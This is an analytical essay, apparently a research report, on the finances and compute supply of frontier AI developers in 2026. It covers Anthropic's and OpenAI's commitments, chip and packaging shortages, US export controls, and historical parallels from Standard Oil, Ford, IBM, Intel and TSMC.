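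A quarterly total of $10 billion and an annual rate close to $50 billion could both be right if OpenAI earned $2.6 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.1 billion in September. In that case, revenue stopped growing in October and November. EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

If OpenAI's compute spending tripled again in 2027, it would reach $150 billion. With revenue still at $50 billion, OpenAI would need at least $100 billion from investors that year. It raised more than that in 2026, but investors expected fast growth when they agreed to pay.

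### The bills that Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic owes about $69.8 billion of its $895 billion in commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the latest quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, so revenue has to keep growing to cover the compute Anthropic has already ordered, before it pays any staff.

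The commitments average roughly $100 billion a year through 2030. That may be manageable for a company whose revenue grew 47% in one quarter, but it would be very hard to meet if growth stopped. By June, customers had agreed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

About $213.8 billion of the commitments is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Its contract for SpaceX's computing capacity lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) found another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments outside the total.

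Even these sums may not be enough to keep Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year. At that pace, it would spend about $100 billion in the twelve months after September, $30 billion more than the commitments due. Unless it made up the difference with new contracts or expensive short-notice compute, its growth would slow.

### Outlasting a rival

In 1990 the economists Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein described how a company with plenty of its own money can drive out one that relies on investors. In their model, investors can't verify a company's profit, so its managers could keep money they owe. Investors prevent this by threatening to stop funding any company that reports poor results. But the threat also gives a rich competitor a reason to cause poor results. It can cut its prices, wait for the investors to leave and then raise prices again.

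Investors can protect the company by promising to fund it through a bad year, but then its managers have less reason to report profits honestly. Investors therefore have to trade off protecting the company against keeping its managers honest.

Price cuts cost the larger company more. If Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices by 20% and sold no more than before, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion a quarter and OpenAI $2.0 billion. Anthropic would benefit only if OpenAI's investors stopped funding it and no one replaced them. That seems unlikely while OpenAI can raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Price cuts would be more likely to work against a start-up whose investors are already nervous.

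In 2026, OpenAI, which relies more on investors than Anthropic does, made what The Straits Times called aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. These cuts are what we would expect if outside capital let a follower sell cheaply and reduce the leader's earnings, but they could also be ordinary competition between companies whose costs are falling.

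### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can fund AI from their advertising businesses, so their AI labs don't have to persuade outside investors each time they need more chips. Google's best model was about five months behind OpenAI's in June, but that lag didn't threaten Google's AI funding as it might have threatened an independent company's.

But their spending is growing faster than the cash they bring in. Epoch AI compared the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle generate from their operations with their spending on buildings and equipment. From 2023 to early 2026, the cash grew by about 23% a year and the spending by about 70%. At those rates, the five companies' combined spending would exceed the cash coming in from around the third quarter of 2026. They would need to find 28% of the money elsewhere one year after that point, and 48% two years after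 it.

On Epoch AI's trend, Alphabet would run out of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) in early 2027 and Meta later that year. But The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the AI boom had already pushed both companies' free cash flow below zero.

Alphabet has responded by selling $85 billion of shares, according to The Decoder. When Alphabet first announced plans for a sale of about that size, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. Alphabet and Meta have also borrowed heavily through bonds.

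Some of the borrowing is hard to see in a company's accounts. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, and the venture owes the debt. *The economics of the AI boom* estimates that the large cloud companies paid for nearly all of their AI building with their own cash three years ago and pay for about 60% of it that way now.

Negative free cash flow is much less dangerous for Google or Meta than it would be for a start-up. Suppose a company has $200 billion of operating cash flow and spends $210 billion on data centres. It is $10 billion short, but cutting that spending by a quarter would leave it with more than $40 billion to spare. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison. Oracle has the least room for error. It spent 174% of its operating cash flow on buildings and equipment in its 2026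 financial year, and its credit rating is one step above junk, according to The Next Web (2026).

Google and Meta used to have cash that nobody else could match. Their advantage over independent developers is now mainly that their profitable businesses make lenders and shareholders willing to provide more money. A downturn in advertising could therefore slow their AI labs even if the labs were doing well.

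### Investing in a competitor

Google has funded Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors. AI Learning Hub reported a further $40 billion investment from Google at a valuation of $350 billion. Google also took part in the private sale in November, along with Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

Many of these investors also sell to Anthropic, so they gain from its spending as well as its profits. Rijo reported that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, which is about 14% of all its commitments. Anthropic spends nearly $60 of every $100 of revenue on compute. If it divided that spending the way it divides its commitments, about $8 of every $100 of revenue would go to Google. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, alongside a deal for Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud,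 according to InterCapital.

Owning part of a rival slightly weakens a company's incentive to compete with it. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic and won $10 billion of annual profit away from it, Google's stake would earn $1 billion less, so its shareholders would still gain $9 billion. That is still a strong reason to compete. Losing cloud sales to Anthropic could matter more, because Google would have to find another customer for the capacity if Anthropic shrank.

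The investment also does not let Google control what Anthropic does. Strategic partners generally hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters.

Investments of this kind helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, but they could also protect a leader. A supplier that wants to sell as many chips as possible gains most from funding its biggest customers, and a small developer that can't promise billions of dollars of orders has little to offer in return. The suppliers' money has mostly gone to companies that were already large.

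### If AI valuations fell

Investors have already become a little less generous. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had also lowered its target. A much larger fall in valuations would affect companies very differently, depending on how much they still needed to raise.

If investors pulled back, small developers would probably suffer first. A company like Z.ai, which was spending several times its revenue on research compute in 2025, has to shrink quickly when funding stops. OpenAI is far bigger, but it still needs investors to cover part of its costs and hasn't yet listed its shares. If its valuation halved, raising $100 billion would mean selling about 14% of the company instead of 7%, which its owners could accept. The greater risk is that investors would refuse to provide that much at any reasonable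 price.

Anthropic sold its shares before any such fall. The money from November plus what it had in September comes to about $264 billion, before fees. Suppose its revenue dropped 30% below the third-quarter rate, to about $47 billion a year, while it paid $70 billion for compute and $22 billion for everything else. The $264 billion would cover the shortfall of about $45 billion a year for nearly six years. If the compute bill rose to $100 billion, the money would last about three and a half years. But part of the $264 billion is a credit line, which banks sometimes withdraw when a company gets into trouble.

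Google and Meta could cut back on building and wait out a fall, which might help them overtake an independent developer that had run out of money. But Google would lose money on its stake in Anthropic, and it has promised to cover some of the rent on data centres built for Anthropic if Fluidstack, which rents them, stops paying. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the computing systems.

The effect of a fall in valuations would depend as much on its cause as on its size. If investors became more cautious but customers kept buying, Anthropic could keep expanding while OpenAI and smaller rivals couldn't, and its lead would grow. If valuations fell because customers were spending less, Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute it had ordered in expectation of much faster growth, and a rival that had ordered less could catch up.

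## Who gets the chips when they are scarce?

Anthropic and OpenAI each raised more than $100 billion in 2026, but suppliers can't turn that much money into new chips and data centres within a few months. In the short run, a developer that wants more compute than it has already ordered mostly has to take it from other buyers.

### Where supply is tight

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers, using processes such as 3nm and 2nm. It then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main method is CoWoS. The servers built with these chips need a building with enough electricity.

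| Step | Main suppliers | Limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Printing circuits | TSMC, with machines from the Dutch company ASML | 3nm and 2nm capacity was short in the third quarter |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | New equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Short, though makers are switching production from consumer electronics |
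| Data centres | Many companies | A one-gigawatt campus takes one to two years to build |
| Installation | Cloud companies | A few weeks to three months |

TSMC's chief executive was already describing packaging capacity as very tight in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that TSMC should be able to package about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives an expected monthly figure of at least 200,000 for 2027, which implies growth of about half that year.

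That is slower than the growth in the computing power of newly installed chips, which Epoch AI estimated at 2.7-fold in 2025. To repeat that growth with about 1.5 times as many wafers, TSMC's customers would have to get about 1.75 times as much computing power from each wafer.

Other parts are scarce too. Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reported that companies making older kinds of chips and packaging firms other than TSMC were raising their prices by the summer. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists memory among the things still in short supply in December. Buildings take the longest. For example, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease in a July filing for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028.

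A price increase at any one of these steps raises the cost of a finished system by a smaller percentage. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. If packaging made up 5% of the cost of a finished system, that increase would make the system only 1% more expensive. Akimitsu concluded that the main danger in such a concentrated supply chain is losing an input altogether. A developer with $50 billion to spend can afford TSMC's higher price, but it also needs a place in TSMC's production schedule.

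### How suppliers choose

Most AI developers don't deal with TSMC directly. TSMC divides its capacity among chip designers, and Nvidia and Apple get most of it, although Amazon has recently gained more 3nm capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). The designers then decide which cloud companies and developers to supply.

Large buyers reserve future chip output through long contracts. InterCapital reported that Google and Broadcom agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips from 2027 to 2031. That is nearly twice the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

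A buyer can also pay before delivery, which helps the supplier finance production and makes the order harder to cancel. A developer without the cash can ask investors to buy the chips and lease them to it, as Anthropic did in the TPU leases that Broadcom guaranteed. Forkast, a news site, reported preliminary plans for another $36 billion of these leases.

Price matters most for capacity that nobody has reserved. The hourly price of renting a GPU (the kind of chip Nvidia sells) rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a dollar bought about 23% less compute. A dollar normally buys more compute over time because new chips are more efficient. Google and Meta avoided much of the increase because they own most of their hardware, and other developers avoided it through fixed-price contracts.

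### If the leader doubles its bid

Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units of compute this year, no matter how much buyers offer. The leader has $40 billion to spend, one follower has $20 billion and everyone else has $40 billion between them. If every buyer spends its whole budget and all pay the same price, each unit costs $1 billion and the leader gets 40 units.

Now the leader doubles its budget to $80 billion. Buyers together have $140 billion for the same 100 units, so the price per unit rises to $1.4 billion. The leader gets about 57 units, not the 80 it could have bought at the old price.

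The leader's extra $40 billion therefore buys only 17 more units, which would have cost $17 billion at the old price. About 43% of the extra money becomes compute for the leader, and the other 57% goes on higher prices. Suppliers make no more chips than before, so the leader's 17 extra units would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Suppliers' costs also stay the same, so their profit rises by the whole $40 billion.

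The follower drops from 20 units to 14, and the compute ratio rises from 2 to 4. The ratio would also be 4 if supply were unlimited, because the leader would have 80 units and the follower 20. So in this example, scarcity gets the leader less compute for its money but doesn't reduce its proportional advantage over the follower. Contracts and rationing can change this result.

| What happens when the leader doubles its budget | Leader's units | Follower's units | Compute ratio | Suppliers' extra profit |
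|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the market price | 57 | 14 | 4.0 | $40 billion |
| The follower doubles its budget too | 50 | 25 | 2.0 | $60 billion |
| The follower has a contract for 20 units at the old price | 53 | 20 | 2.7 | $40 billion |
| The leader has a contract for 40 units at the old price | 64 | 12 | 5.3 | $40 billion |
| Suppliers limit the leader to 50 units | 50 | 17 | 3.0 | $20 billion |

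A buyer that signed a contract before the bidding began does much better than it would at the market price. The last row also shows that suppliers earn $20 billion less when they hold the leader back than when they let it buy as much as it can, so they would need a good reason to limit its purchases.

### Which way scarcity pushes

High prices do the least harm to the developer that earns the most from each chip. Suppose the leader earns $50 million per megawatt, Dylan Patel's highest figure for Anthropic, while a follower earns $20 million and both pay $12 million. If a shortage raises the cost to $18 million, the leader still has $32 million of its $38 million margin left to reinvest, while the follower has only $2 million of its $8 million.

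This assumes that both developers pay the same price. But suppliers negotiate their largest contracts one at a time, so they can charge the leader more. The leader's main protection is being able to buy from another supplier.

Suppliers also have reasons to keep several customers in business. A customer that bought most of a supplier's output could demand lower prices, or seriously hurt the supplier by switching to its own chips. Helping a large customer's weaker competitors might therefore be worth losing some profit this year.

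Nvidia's behaviour fits this fairly well. In November 2025 it committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At the time, Anthropic's revenue was less than half of OpenAI's, and it relied heavily on chips from Amazon and Google. AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor, is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside a deal for two gigawatts of AMD chips, according to Forkast. But both companies may simply have wanted a fast-growing customer, so these deals don't show whether either would deliberately hold back a company that was already far ahead.

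TSMC also divides its output among several chip designers. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, according to Yang (2026), *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. The shift seems to be a response to demand for AMD's processors, which AI agents need, rather than an attempt to weaken Nvidia.

Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which lets it bargain with them but protects it much less against a shortage at TSMC, which all three depend on. Chip designers are starting to consider Intel for packaging, but TSMC still does nearly all of it.

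### Renting from a rival

Google could have kept the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs for DeepMind, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI reported that about half of Google's machine-learning compute already goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's own models.

Google may not have given up much, though. The new TPUs start to arrive in 2027, which leaves some time to arrange extra production for Anthropic. Google is also Anthropic's supplier and shareholder, so it earns money when Anthropic grows. Still, the deal shows that a chip owner may choose to supply a competitor, even one with a better model.

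SpaceX's deal with Anthropic moved existing compute from one developer to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month after the first two months. SpaceX said it was earning money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

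SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1. Communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link the site to the company's other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The chips were worth more to Anthropic, which could use them straight away and had customers waiting.

Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. If its $15 billion a year had bought only Colossus 1, Anthropic would have paid about $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI paid roughly $2 in 2025, judging by reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud compute while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The actual difference is smaller because Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2. If that part contained another 200,000 H100-equivalents, for example, Anthropic would have paid about $3.40.

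Anthropic's deal with SpaceX later grew to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. The payments also help a competitor, since Elon Musk plans to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributed to the AI business.

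From January 2027, either company can give 90 days' notice to end one of the two agreements, and from March it can do the same for the other. SpaceX can therefore take the chips back if its own models improve or another customer offers more. Musk wrote that the agreements' short term was SpaceX's idea.

In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that SpaceX could leave before the long-term capacity Anthropic has ordered is ready to replace what SpaceX supplies. Some of that capacity depends on suppliers first getting finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic has $213.8 billion in commitments that are conditional or that it can end, and only about $4.3 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027.

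Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI when it signed with SpaceX, so the shortage didn't stop the second-place company from expanding quickly. SpaceX's own AI developer, which was much further behind, gave up compute. Both facts fit the view that the top few developers stay close to each other while pulling away from the rest. But Anthropic paid heavily for its growth, and much of the benefit went to SpaceX.

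### When governments divide the supply

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January.

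The January rule puts American customers first. An exporter must show that its Chinese sales won't delay any American order or take factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips. Chinese customers also can't receive more than half as many units of a product as American customers have received.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in its third quarter. It has since stopped shipping them and doesn't include any in its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

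Chinese developers had also been renting chips in other countries. A new rule restricted this on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

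The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Nvidia responded by telling server makers to stop shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

By early December, a Chinese developer's options looked like this.

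| Way to get American chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | Legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them |
| Buy more advanced chips | The US government normally refuses a licence |
| Buy through a subsidiary abroad | The US government normally refuses a licence |
| Rent from a data centre in another country | The chip supplier needs a licence above the threshold |
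| Build a data centre in the United States and use it from China | Legal |
| Smuggle chips | Illegal, but apparently common |

The ban on buying through subsidiaries dates from 2023, and American officials restated it in May, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The last two rows draw on *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. For comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, though many Chinese companies share the smuggled chips.

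Trade statistics provide some of the evidence for smuggling. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the difference has legitimate explanations, because China counts goods by where they were made and the figures include ordinary servers. But many shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000–450,000 per server, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could cost that much.

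Export controls probably widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, but they do little to help one American developer beat another, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all benefit when Chinese companies can't buy chips. According to Nanos and colleagues, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Any American developer with enough money could buy them.

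China can restrict supplies too. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips and power equipment. Akimitsu notes that gallium isn't geologically scarce, so other countries could build their own refineries, but this would take time. In the meantime, a cut-off could affect every American developer through the suppliers they share.

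## What happened to earlier firms that reinvested their way to dominance?

Standard Oil, Ford, IBM, Intel and TSMC each turned an early success into lower costs or better products, and used the proceeds to get further ahead. Four of the five later lost much of their lead.

| Firm | What it reinvested | Largest lead | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 35% of profit, 1882–1906 | 90–95% of US refining capacity, 1880 | Shrank to 64% by 1911, when a court broke up the company |
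| Ford | About 69% of profit, 1912–1916 | 96% of cheap cars in the US, about 1913 | Lost to General Motors by 1927 |
| IBM | $5 billion on one family of computers, twice its 1962 revenue | 70–80% of mainframes, late 1960s | Lasted about two decades, until small computers mattered more |
| Intel | 20% of revenue on plants and equipment, 2011 | About 80% of PC processors | Lost the manufacturing lead to TSMC around 2018 |
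| TSMC | 50% of revenue on plants and equipment, 2011 | About 70% of contract chipmaking, 2025 | Continues |

The second column mixes shares of profit and shares of revenue, so it doesn't rank the firms.

### Standard Oil's cheap transport

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil took control of American oil refining in the 1870s. It shipped so much oil that railways couldn't risk losing its business, so they gave it large rebates and even a share of what its competitors paid them, according to Macmillan's *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Trust*. Cheaper transport let Standard undercut other refiners and press them to sell, and each refinery it bought gave it more freight to bargain with. According to Citizendium's *Standard Oil Company*, the railways also cooperated because Standard guaranteed each of them a fixed share of the traffic, which ended their rate wars.

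Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, traced how Standard's share then declined.

| Standard Oil's share of | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 90–95% | 82% | 70%, falling to 64% |
| Kerosene sales | 90–95% | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline sales | no figure | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil sales | no figure | 85% | 31% |

Standard Oil lost market share mainly because new oil fields gave other refiners crude oil that it didn't control. Production roughly tripled between 1876 and 1882, mainly in Pennsylvania's Bradford field, and Standard couldn't build pipelines and tanks fast enough to handle it. Its share of refining fell to about 75% by 1884, though it later regained some of what it had lost.

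The Gulf Coast discoveries after 1900 hurt Standard more. It bought only about a tenth of the region's oil, partly because Texas had brought an antitrust case against Standard's local affiliate, and partly because the crude yielded little kerosene, the product Standard cared about most. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company (later Texaco) built their businesses on the oil Standard didn't buy. Meanwhile, kerosene fell from 86% of the value of refined products in 1879 to 27% in 1914, as cars and ships created demand for gasoline and fuel oil.

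Although Standard's share shrank between about 1879 and 1909, total refinery output grew more than eightfold, so the company was probably refining about six times as much oil by the end. Even the break-up tripled Rockefeller's wealth, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*.

### Ford's falling prices

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and began to mass-produce it in 1913. The moving assembly line cut the labour needed to put together a chassis from 12.5 hours that summer to 2 hours and 38 minutes in December. In 1914 Ford made about 20 cars per employee, and the rest of the American industry made about four.

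The table uses figures from the court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), a case about what Ford should do with its profits.

| Year ending | Cars sold | Profit | Profit per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1910 | 18,664 | $4.5 million | $242 |
| September 1912 | 68,544 | $13.1 million | $190 |
| September 1914 | 248,307 | $30.3 million | $122 |
| July 1916 | 472,350 | $60.0 million | $127 |

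Ford earned about half as much on each car in 1916 as in 1910 but sold 25 times as many. It earned $140 million between October 1912 and July 1916 and kept $97 million of it. In the last of those years, it kept 88% of its earnings.

The price of a Ford car had started above $900 and was $440 by 1916. Ford then cut it to $360 and planned to make 800,000 cars the following year. If the cost of each car had stayed the same, profit per car would have fallen to about $47 and total profit to about $38 million. The cut made sense only if larger volume lowered costs further, or if Ford cared more about growth than that year's profit.

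John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of Ford Motor Company, sued to stop its expansion and get larger dividends. Henry Ford said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the business. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argued that Ford also had a commercial motive he couldn't safely admit. To keep its near-monopoly, the company needed cash for its enormous River Rouge factory and for wages of $5 a day, which helped keep unions out and the assembly line running.

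The Michigan Supreme Court let the factory go ahead but ordered Ford to pay a very large dividend, so Henry Ford couldn't keep all the profit in the business even though he owned 58% of the shares. The company also ran out of cash in 1920. Anthropic's founders, who have just over half of the votes on most matters, are probably safer from a suit like the one against Ford, since Roe thinks a company could easily defend such spending today as a business judgement.

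### When experience protects the leader

Part of Ford's advantage came from learning by doing, where a firm's costs fall as it makes more of a product. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) studies when this entrenches a leader. In their model, two firms with somewhat different products set prices for one buyer after another, and each sale lowers the seller's future costs. The firm that has sold more can charge less and so win more sales. It has an extra reason to cut its price, because a sale it wins is one its rival can't learn from.

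Cabral and Riordan found conditions under which dominance reinforces itself in this way, but also constructed examples in which it doesn't, even when a firm has nothing left to learn after two sales. When the leader's advantage grows with the length of its lead, learning is good for society but bad for the firms, probably because both cut their prices heavily to get the early sales. If firms can also save money by leaving the market, a leader may price low to drive its rival out. Bolton and Scharfstein's rich firm needed its rival's investors to lose patience, but here the leader's lower costs can be enough.

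The leader's cost advantage depends heavily on continuing to sell more than the follower. Suppose the cost of making a car falls by 20% each time a firm's total output doubles, and the leader has made 400,000 cars and the follower 100,000. The leader's cost per car is then 36% lower. If each firm makes another 100,000 cars, the difference shrinks to about 26%, because the follower has doubled its total output and the leader has added only a quarter. To preserve its original advantage, the leader has to keep outselling the follower four to one. If both switch to a new kind of car, the advantage may disappear.

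This is roughly how General Motors beat Ford. According to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2023), 47% of all cars in the United States were Model Ts by 1922. Alfred Sloan, who later ran General Motors, recalled that its Chevrolet brand had about 4% of the market in 1921 and that competing directly with Ford on price would have been suicidal. General Motors instead offered better-equipped cars for somewhat more money and changed its models every year.

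Raff (1991), in *Making Cars and Making Money in the Interwar Automobile Industry*, argued that General Motors' yearly models mattered less than a manufacturing change, the use of common parts in different cars. General Motors could then offer variety and still keep the savings from large volume. Raff estimated that Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's costs by 1926 or 1927, about 13 years after the assembly line started. Clarke's *Trust and power* notes that Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927 because its market share had slumped.

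Reasoning models, by contrast, spread to OpenAI's rivals within months.

### IBM's bet on System/360

IBM already had about two-thirds of the American computer market in 1961, but programs written for one of its machines often wouldn't run on another. It decided to replace these machines with a single family, System/360, whose models would all run the same software. Development cost twice the company's 1962 revenue of $2.5 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. IBM's own history calls the decision extremely risky, because managers had good technical and marketing arguments for improving products that already sold well.

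By comparison, Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate, but they are spread over many more years than IBM's project was.

Customers ordered more than 1,000 of IBM's System/360s in the first month. A company could start with a small machine and move to a larger one without rewriting its programs, so each sale made the next more likely. The software customers had written also made it expensive to switch to another manufacturer. IBM's share of mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used, reached 70–80%. Its revenue was $5.3 billion in 1967, according to the website History of Computer Communications.

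The technology still spread. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, left IBM in 1970 and founded a company that sold cheaper machines able to run IBM's software. Customers could move to these machines without replacing their software, so they avoided the switching costs that had protected IBM from incompatible computers.

IBM lost its wider dominance because of smaller computers. When it launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft to save time. Other companies could buy the same parts and soon sold compatible machines, so much of the profit went to the two suppliers. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. It still led in mainframes, but mainframes had become a much smaller part of computing.

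### Intel with and without AMD

IBM didn't want to depend on a single company for its processors, so it insisted that Intel let another firm make them too. That firm was AMD, which later became Intel's main competitor.

Intel used its high profits on processors to build new plants, which made smaller transistors, which in turn made the next processors faster and cheaper. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, tested whether competition from AMD made Intel innovate faster. They used quarterly data on prices, costs, quality and sales from 1993 to 2004, when the two companies sold about 95% of PC processors. They estimated how much customers cared about price and quality and how efficiently each company innovated, then simulated the market without AMD.

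| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of innovation | 100 | 104.2 |
| Industry R&D spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Benefit to customers per year, compared with a market with AMD | | $12 billion lower |

Without AMD, Intel would innovate slightly faster, by 4.2%, but would spend twice as much on R&D to do it. Processors don't wear out, so Intel would have to compete with the chips it had already sold, and people would upgrade only for a big enough improvement. Higher prices would also let Intel keep more of the value of each improvement. Customers would still be worse off, because prices would be about 50% higher.

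Ford faced a similar problem in the 1920s, when people who wanted cheap transport could buy a used Model T instead of a new one. The company relied mainly on price cuts and didn't replace the design until its market share had slumped.

The result for Intel reverses in the simulations, with competition speeding up innovation, if new customers arrive fast enough or if customers care a lot about quality and little about price. Both conditions fit the AI market of 2026 fairly well. The number of users is growing quickly, and the customers in Zhang and colleagues' study cared much more about capability than price. But most of those customers pay by use and don't own a model, so the 4.2% figure is not a valid estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic.

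Goettler and Gordon simulated two equally capable companies, where the one behind could learn from the leader. With the amount of copying they estimated for Intel and AMD, the companies took turns leading. Without any copying, the follower eventually fell so far behind that it stopped trying, and then the leader slowed down too. Two companies innovated faster than one only when copying was moderate. Defences against distillation might therefore slow a leading AI developer if they worked so well that its rivals gave up.

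AMD's access to customers mattered too. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle claims that it had rewarded computer makers for using only Intel's chips. In the simulations, shutting AMD out of more of the market raised innovation until Intel had half the market to itself, then lowered it. Customers gained a little from limited exclusion but lost from complete exclusion.

### How TSMC overtook Intel

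The data in that study stop in 2004, when Intel still had the best factories in the industry. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987 with nearly half of its capital from the government, used a different reinvestment loop. It designed no chips, so companies could give it their designs without helping a competitor. Their combined orders paid for new plants and gave TSMC experience with many kinds of chip. Intel turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone, and as smartphone sales grew, much of the work of making smartphone chips went to TSMC.

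The two companies' accounts show how differently they reinvested.

| | Revenue | Spending on plants and equipment | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2011 | $54.0 billion | $10.8 billion | 20% |
| TSMC, 2011 | $14.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 50% |
| Intel, 2021 | $79.0 billion | $18.7 billion | 24% |
| TSMC, 2021 | $56.8 billion | $30.0 billion | 53% |

Intel also spent $14.1 billion buying back its own shares in 2011, more than it spent on plants. TSMC reinvested a larger share of its revenue and eventually overtook Intel in both spending and technology, as the growth equation would suggest.

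But spending doesn't explain all of it. Intel invested more in plants than TSMC did in both 2017 and 2018, just as it was falling behind. It had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016, but it tried such a large shrink in one step that too many chips came out faulty. Volume production didn't start until 2019. TSMC had a comparable process in 2018 and now makes some of Intel's chips. AMD, which had given up its own factories in 2009, moved its best processors to TSMC, and its share of the server processor market rose from under 1% in 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2024.

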